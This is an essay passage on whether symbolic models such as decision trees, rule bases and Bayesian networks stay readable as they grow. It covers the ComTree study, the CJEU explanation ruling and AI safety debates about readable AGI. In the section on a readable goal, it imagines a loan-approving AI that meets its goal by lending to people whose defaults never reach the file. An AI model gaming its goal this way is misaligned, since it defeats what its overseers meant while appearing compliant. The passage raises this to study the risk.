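Language models can also help to choose a readable model in the first place. *Beyond Interpretability* (Jia, Chen and colleagues, 2025) did this for programs that adjust streaming video quality to network speed. An existing method had produced a 31-leaf decision tree that performed worse on fast 5G networks than a simple traditional method. The researchers thought the tree was too cautious, so they edited it to choose the highest quality more often. Its score fell slightly on both fast and slow networks, so being able to read every test in the tree had not enabled them to predict the effect of changing one.

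An alternative method, ComTree, finds all the trees within a small margin of the best one (a Rashomon set) and has two language models compare them in pairs. It discards a tree only if both models rate it harder to understand than the other tree in the pair. The resulting trees performed better than the existing tree and had about a fifth as many nodes.

A developer using ComTree reads the same tree that runs, so faithfulness is not a problem. If the language models judge badly, the developer gets a less readable tree but not a false account of it. The judgments were only moderately stable, with 60% consistency between runs. Jia and colleagues also used language models in place of engineers to test whether the chosen trees were easier to improve. This is weaker evidence than a test with people, because a tree that suits a language model may not suit a developer.

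### Grouping the trees of a forest

A summary can also be a picture. *Cluster-Based Random Forest Visualization and Interpretation* (Sondag, Meinecke and colleagues, 2025) presents a program meant as a compromise between drawing every tree in a random forest and replacing the forest with one simplified tree. The program groups similar trees and shows which inputs the trees in each group test, at what depth, and which rules they use. A user can then open a group and look at the individual trees.

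The program decides which trees are similar by comparing both their predictions and their rules, including the thresholds. It ignores the order of the tests, so it treats a tree that tests income and then age as identical to one that tests age and then income if their rules are the same. Methods that compare only the shapes of trees would count the two as different.

The group sizes matter when reading such a picture. Suppose a forest has 100 trees in groups of 60, 20 and 20, and the picture shows one typical tree from each group. If the tree from the largest group votes to approve a loan and the other two vote to refuse it, most of the trees on screen refuse the loan, although the forest approves it by about 60 votes to 40. Even a reader who takes the sizes into account can get a close case wrong, because trees in the same group sometimes disagree.

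Sondag and colleagues required the picture to represent the forest faithfully. They evaluated the system with a case study on types of glass and a small study in which users thought aloud, then filled in questionnaires about how usable and valuable they found it. Questionnaires can show that people like a picture, but not that it is accurate. One could test accuracy by having users predict the forest's answers from the picture and counting how often they are right.

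### What a fixed-size explanation has to leave out

Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, argues that all these summaries must get worse as models grow. Too much information overwhelms people, so an explanation can only be so long. An explanation of a larger model therefore has to leave out more detail, and nobody can recover the full model from it.

An explanation with room for ten conditions can include most of the loan tree's, since its paths contain 12 in total. The paths of the evenly branching tree with 500 leaves contain 4,488, so the same explanation can include only about 0.2% of them. Sarkar accepts that diagrams can convey more than text in the same space, but a large enough tree will still have too many conditions to fit.

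The argument is sound for models whose parts all contain different information. But much of a model's size can be repetition. For example, a few rules or a single sentence can replace the trees for the document pairs and the light switches. The loss therefore depends on how much a model can be shortened without changing its answers, which we can't tell from its number of parts.

An explanation can also be short and exact if it answers a narrow question. "You have a clean record and asked for less than 5,000" is a complete reason for approving that loan, whether the tree has five leaves or 500. It leaves out how the tree decides other applications, which this applicant may not need to know.

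Sarkar points out that people explain themselves to each other in the same selective way. A child who has eaten his brother's dessert says that the brother stole a sausage from him first, and nobody expects an account of his whole mind. A good answer depends on what the listener wants to know, so users of very large models may need better ways to specify that. Sarkar expects explanations to fall behind as models grow more complex, but considers this less serious than it sounds, because people can often use a model safely without an explanation when little is at stake. This reasoning does not help people whose loan or contract depends on the result.

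### A refused phone contract

In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on what kind of explanation people can demand for an automated decision about them. A mobile phone company in Austria had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, and the customer wanted to know how the agency had arrived at it. EU data protection law gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions.

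In case C-203/22, the Court held that the agency must give a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Handing over a complex mathematical formula, such as an algorithm, or describing every step in detail is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. By this standard, a bank could not meet its duty to a refused applicant by sending all 500 leaves of its tree, even though every leaf is readable.

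The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell the customer how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is close to the question about the smallest change, which is easy to answer for a tree of any size but can be hard for a neural network. A bank with a tree could write, "We would have approved a loan of less than 5,000." A bank with a network might only be able to name a change that would have led to approval, without knowing whether a smaller one would have been enough.

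The ruling also covers companies that refuse to explain a decision because the details are trade secrets, as the owner of COMPAS does with its formula. Such a company must give the details to the data protection authority or the court, which weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see.

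## Would an advanced AI built from symbols be readable?

Most of the models described so far do one job, such as approving loans or diagnosing infections. AI safety researchers study artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can handle about as wide a range of tasks as a person can. Today's most capable AI systems are neural networks. Some researchers have hoped that an equally capable system made of rules, trees or Bayesian networks would be easier to understand, and therefore safer.

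### A bank accused of discrimination

In *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky imagine a bank whose learning program recommends which mortgage applications to approve. A rejected applicant sues for racial discrimination, and the bank replies that the program never sees anyone's race. But the bank's approval rate for black applicants has been falling, and when ten apparently equally qualified people apply as a test, the program accepts the white applicants and rejects the black ones.

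Bostrom and Yudkowsky write that if the program uses a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why it decides as it does. They call a learner based on decision trees or Bayesian networks "much more transparent to programmer inspection". An auditor might discover that such a learner uses the addresses of people who were born in, or used to live in, very poor areas.

An auditor could discover that even in a tree with 500 leaves, because a text search for "address" would find every test that uses it. The discovery would be harder if the tree had no addresses but tested each applicant's school, bank branch and employer, which together gave the same information. No single test would then look suspicious, and the auditor would have to work out what several tests do together.

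Bostrom and Yudkowsky hope that people might verify what an AGI was trying to do by inspecting its design, even if they couldn't predict everything it would do. Similarly, the programmers of Deep Blue, which beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov, couldn't predict its moves but had good reason to expect them to lead towards a win.

Muehlhauser, who quoted the mortgage example in 2013, described a policy that this view suggests, which is to invest disproportionately in transparent methods and in ways to make opaque methods more transparent. The policy makes sense only if transparent methods stay readable at the size an AGI would need, which is why Muehlhauser's question about 100,000 rules matters.

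### The sprinkler without its name

In *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, John Wentworth (2022) argues that symbolic models look readable mainly because people have named their parts. His example is a small causal graph in which the season affects both rain and sprinkler use. Either can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery.

The program that runs this graph would calculate the same answers if someone replaced "sprinkler" and the other four names with random strings. The same graph could also describe a person's sleep. The season affects room temperature and exercise, both affect how well the person sleeps, and sleep affects how much they get done the next day.

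A researcher studying a neuron wants to know what it responds to in the world, such as trees. According to Wentworth, someone with a graph whose nodes are unnamed faces the same problem. Names don't solve it, because a node called "tree" might really respond to anything tall and green. Wentworth suggests we may be lucky that neural networks are ahead of symbolic AI, since their unlabelled parts at least make our ignorance obvious.

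Names can mislead. MYCIN's term "significance" came to cover two different things. But the argument is weaker for quantities that people measure. The label "income" in the loan tree is right because the bank feeds the income figure from the application form into that test. Someone with a rain gauge could check the node for rain. Labels are most doubtful for quantities that nobody measures, such as a hidden node that a program added because it improved predictions. An AGI would presumably need many such quantities.

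Commenters on the post replied that symbolic models offer more than names. When people design a model by hand, they give each part a job and think about how the parts fit together. A Bayesian network also restricts what its parts can do. Each node has a table of probabilities, and a known procedure combines the tables. Anyone who builds a Bayesian network knows from the start that it works this way. If researchers discovered that a neural network was carrying out the same procedure on a huge network of unlabelled nodes, they would count that as major progress, even though they still wouldn't know what the nodes represented.

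Only part of this advantage remains if a program learns the network from data. People still know the procedure, but nobody chose what each node does. A fair comparison must use two learned models, because no hand-built model can do what large neural networks do.

### How an AI would know that tires are black

In a comment on Cole Wyeth's *Glass box learners want to be black box* (2025), the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains why building an AGI by hand won't work. An AGI has to know that tires are usually black, and either programmers wrote this fact into its source code or the AI learned it.

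If programmers wrote in the fact that tires are black, they also had to write in everything else the AI needs to know. Tires alone take several rules, because some kinds aren't black and muddy ones don't look black. An adult knows perhaps 20,000 words. At only ten rules per word, that makes 200,000 rules, over 30 times as many as XCON had when its developers were struggling to maintain it. Cyc's developers reached about 30 million assertions. Source code of this kind would be as hard to understand as any other enormous rule base.

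If the AI learns the colour of tires, people only need to write the learning program, which can be short and clear. But Byrnes points out that this was already true of GPT-3, a 2020 language model that Yudkowsky counts as inscrutable. People can read the procedure that trained it, but not what it learned. Wyeth agrees that learning could be more legible, since nobody fully understands why neural networks do well on new cases, but thinks this has more to do with the theory of learning than with how a model stores its knowledge.

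A learned symbolic model might still be clearer than a learned neural network if it needs fewer parts. In a review of Wentworth's post, Byrnes agreed with its main point but called the title too strong, and gave two examples:

| | Symbolic model | Neural network |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unlabelled parts, small task | 5 | 5,000 |
| Time to read them at ten seconds each | Under a minute | About 14 hours |
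| Unlabelled parts, AGI | 1 trillion | 1 quadrillion |
| Time to read them at ten seconds each | 1.4 million working years | 1.4 billion working years |

The symbolic model is a thousand times smaller in both examples. This makes it clearly easier to understand for the small task, but makes no practical difference for the AGI, because nobody could read either model. Byrnes suggested "Logic / Probability / Etc. Systems can be giant inscrutable messes too" as a more defensible title. Today's probabilistic programs typically have a handful of parts that people can interpret, but Byrnes expects an AGI of this type to have billions of unlabelled nodes and connections, inferred from data.

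For some tasks the symbolic version is much clearer. A one-line program can add hours on a clock, so that 9 + 5 gives 2. Small neural networks trained on this kind of arithmetic have learned to do it with sines and cosines, which is much harder to follow. Byrnes considers such examples unrepresentative, because the one-line program has no unlabelled parts and no AGI could manage a real-world task that way. A more realistic comparison, in Byrnes's view, is between an image classifier with 100 million weights and one written as five million lines of Python with a million meaningless variable names. The Python code is somewhat clearer, but at ten seconds a line it would take about seven working years to read, and the reader still wouldn't know what the variables stood for.

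### Is the subject to blame?

In *Giant (In)scrutable Matrices* (2023), the blogger 1a3orn argues that the difficulty of interpreting advanced AI has little to do with neural networks. A network that recognises images builds up from lines and curves to eyes and faces, but text can be about anything, including things that couldn't exist. A model that predicts all human text as well as GPT-4, a leading model at the time, has to represent much of this subject matter somehow. 1a3orn therefore predicts "with high confidence" that any such model would be hard to interpret at first, whatever its parts were.

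According to the post, people probably don't have a better alternative either. Brains, the other known example of general intelligence, are even harder to study than neural networks. Their neurons fire at irregular times, and just measuring the strength of one connection could be a major undertaking, while a computer can print any weight in a neural network immediately.

Nobody can test the prediction directly, because no symbolic model predicts text nearly as well as neural networks do. The closest evidence comes from OpenAI's sparse networks, whose circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in equally accurate ordinary networks. A model's form therefore affects how much there is to read. But while a 16-fold reduction would cut 5,000 parts to about 300, it would still leave about 60 trillion of a quadrillion parts, far too many for people to read.

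1a3orn is fairly optimistic about reading neural networks anyway, and compares them to Tycho Brahe's vast tables of astronomical observations. Someone in 1600 might have called the planets' movements inscrutable, but Kepler used the tables to discover the laws of planetary motion. The comparison is encouraging if networks contain similar laws. A few laws can replace a long table of planetary positions, but probably not a long list of facts about tires, shirts and table manners.

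### What Legg proved

Wyeth supports the same conclusion with mathematics, while describing the essay as mostly intuitive speculation. Its main theorem comes from Shane Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*

The theorem is about endless sequences of 0s and 1s that a computer program can produce. A sequence's complexity is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces it. A predictor is a program that reads the sequence so far and guesses the next digit. It learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. Legg proved that any predictor that can learn every sequence of complexity up to *n* must have a complexity of at least *n*, give or take a fixed amount. This holds even if the predictor has unlimited time and data.

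The proof is short:

1. Take any predictor.
2. Write a program that asks it for its next guess, outputs the opposite digit, and repeats this forever.
3. The predictor gets every digit of this sequence wrong, so it never learns it.
4. The new program is only slightly longer than the predictor, because it consists of the predictor and a few extra instructions.

Suppose the extra instructions take 50 bits. A 1,000-bit predictor then fails on some sequence with a complexity of at most 1,050 bits. To learn every sequence with a complexity of up to one million bits, a predictor needs at least 999,950 bits.

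Wyeth applies this to language models. The algorithm that trains one is fairly simple, but the trained model that people use as a predictor, including its weights, is highly complicated. Wyeth expects that people could probably write a fairly short algorithm for AGI too, but that it would learn and modify itself until it looked like random noise.

The theorem doesn't prove that this will happen, because it covers predictors that can learn *every* sequence up to some complexity. An AI has to predict only one world, and a complex sequence can be easy to predict. Legg's example starts with a long string of random digits and continues with zeros forever. A predictor that always answers "0" learns it, however complex the beginning is. Legg also proved that some sequences can be learned only by complex predictors. The theorem doesn't show which kind of sequence the world resembles.

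The theorem also concerns total size rather than readability. Legg shows how to build a predictor nearly as short as the theorem allows. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side and copies one whose output matches the sequence so far. To determine how long to wait for them, it stores the number of these programs that produce endless sequences. If *n* is one million, that number can have about 300,000 decimal digits, and the rest of the code is short.

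Legg's predictor is transparent in form, since its method is simple and the number has an exact meaning, but a person who read it would learn almost nothing about what it will predict next. They would learn a great deal from an encyclopedia of the same length. So we can't infer from a model's minimum length whether people can understand it part by part.

Wyeth also cites Blum's speedup theorem, which shows that for any program that solves certain problems, a much faster one exists. A commenter sketched a proof in which the faster programs replace long calculations with stored answers, which can make them as hard to learn from as Ken Thompson's table of chess moves.

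Wyeth doubts that starting from a short algorithm makes an AI safe if it later turns itself into noise. A complicated algorithm with the same aim might be about as safe. But Wyeth thinks a deeper understanding of intelligence could lead to much safer algorithms, partly because designers could choose the aim more wisely.

### Large programs that teams understand

People have built very large, useful symbolic models that they understand well enough to work with. The game engine Unity simulates physical objects, Pixar's RenderMan calculates how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz simulates how epidemics spread around the world. Such programs may be too complex for one person to understand completely, but a team can divide the work, find the part that causes an error and correct it.

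These simulators apply a few general principles to many cases. RenderMan uses the same optics for a tire and a teapot, and an artist specifies the shape and colour of each. An AGI would need the artist's knowledge as well as the optics. It would also need ideas that have no ordinary name, such as the hunches that lead a physicist towards a proof. A language model could suggest names for them, as one did for the groups in Patel's circuit graphs, but somebody would still have to check them.

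### Checking without reading

A more promising argument for symbolic models is that people can restrict what a learning program can build. The bank could allow only trees in which a missed payment never turns a refusal into an approval. Every tree the program learned, whatever its size, would then be free of the fault with the guarantor, and nobody would have to read the tree to know it.

Programmers already use this idea. If a programming language allows only loops with a fixed number of rounds, every program in it eventually stops. No method can tell, for every program in an ordinary language, whether it will stop.

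Unlike most advantages of symbolic models, this one doesn't disappear as the model grows. But, as with checking a finished model, people have to state the property they want, and nobody knows how to write "never manipulates people" as a restriction on rules or nodes. Neural networks can also have such guarantees. For example, if a network of ReLU units has no negative weights, its output never falls when one of its inputs rises.

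### A readable goal

Another hope is to divide an AGI into a model of the world and a goal, and to make only the goal readable. The model might need a billion parts, because an AGI would have to know things that people don't. The goal, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky wanted people to verify, could be much shorter.

Suppose a bank gives an AI the goal of approving as many loans as possible that customers will repay. The goal is easy to read, but the AI gets its concept of "repay" from its model of the world. If that concept is closer to "no default on file", the AI could pursue its goal by lending to people whose defaults never reach the file. An auditor reading the goal would see the same words either way. Wentworth's problem with labels therefore applies here too, but only to the concepts that the goal mentions. Checking those few concepts is much easier than checking a billion, unless the definitions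 of the few depend on most of the others.

People would also have to build an AI that keeps its knowledge separate from its decision-making. In a language model, both are mixed in the same weights, so there is no separate goal to read.

### A plan for a readable model of the world

Thane Ruthenis, who works on the mathematical theory of agents, thinks the model of the world could be readable too. *Research Agenda* (Ruthenis, 2025) proposes a program with no goals of its own that would turn data into a symbolic model of the world. Ruthenis expects that reading the model would be like getting to know a vast codebase while learning new physics from a textbook.

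The main evidence for this possibility is that people already have something like it. Their working memory is small, yet they understand the body in terms of organs, tissues and cells. They can also ignore most of what they know, so when they work out how a trade dispute will affect a friend's job, they think about the friend's employer and leave out every other company. Ruthenis concludes that the world itself divides into levels, and that each step between them is simple for someone who knows the earlier steps.

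The proposed method is compression. The program would look for the shortest complete description of its data, measuring length in a language people can read, such as Python. To avoid repetition, the program would define each shared idea once and refer back to it. Python code can also describe a neural network, but each weight would add to the length, so Ruthenis expects a clearer description to be shorter. If the program needed a new language, it would first have to define that language in Python, which would give readers a place to start.

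Earlier attempts to learn symbolic models mostly failed because it is hard to search through symbolic structures for the right one. Ruthenis accepts this and requires only the output to be symbolic, so the search could use other methods.

Wyeth and Ruthenis draw nearly opposite conclusions about how compression affects readability. Wyeth points out that a perfectly compressed object looks like noise, because any visible pattern would allow further compression. Ruthenis expects compression to reveal structure. Both effects are real. Ten rules about pairs of documents are both shorter and much clearer than a tree with 2,047 leaves. But a program that only minimizes length would also remove things that help a reader, such as meaningful names, examples and the reasons for a rule, which MYCIN's readers badly missed. Ruthenis expects some of this and hopes practical adjustments can reduce it.

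In the comments, one reader cited Legg's theorem as an objection. Ruthenis replied that the theorem requires a powerful predictor to be complex, but not to be an indivisible mess. Wikipedia is also far too complex for anyone to hold in mind all at once, but people can use it because they look up only what they need.

The reply is right about the theorem, but looking up one item could still be a lot of work. Suppose every definition uses five others, and this continues for five layers. A reader who knew none of them might have to learn 3,905 other definitions to understand the first, which would take nearly 11 hours at ten seconds each. The number would be lower if some definitions were shared or the reader already knew some of the concepts. Wikipedia also has the advantage over a compressed model that its authors write for readers.

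Byrnes doubts that a program without goals could learn a good enough model of the world. It could study the wrinkles in shirts endlessly, for example, and Byrnes thinks that only something with wants of its own can decide what is worth learning. Ruthenis answered that people could make that choice by giving the program data about one subject. A model of one subject would probably be easier to read, but it would cover much less than an AGI needs to know.

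Wyeth objected that the plan seems to need a revolution in program induction, the study of how computers can learn programs from examples, and called its goal "a distant point on a nearly blank map". Ruthenis replied that the plan draws on different mathematics, including work on abstraction by Wentworth and David Lorell. When Ruthenis published the agenda, the theory for learning abstractions was well developed, but the theory for recognising a known concept in a new form was still informal. Almost no work had been done on how to divide raw data into suitable examples.

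Ruthenis has since put the chance of having the necessary theory at about 50% by the end of 2027 and 80% by the end of 2028. Even with the theory, a program that runs fast enough might require another discovery as important as deep learning, although Ruthenis doesn't expect that.
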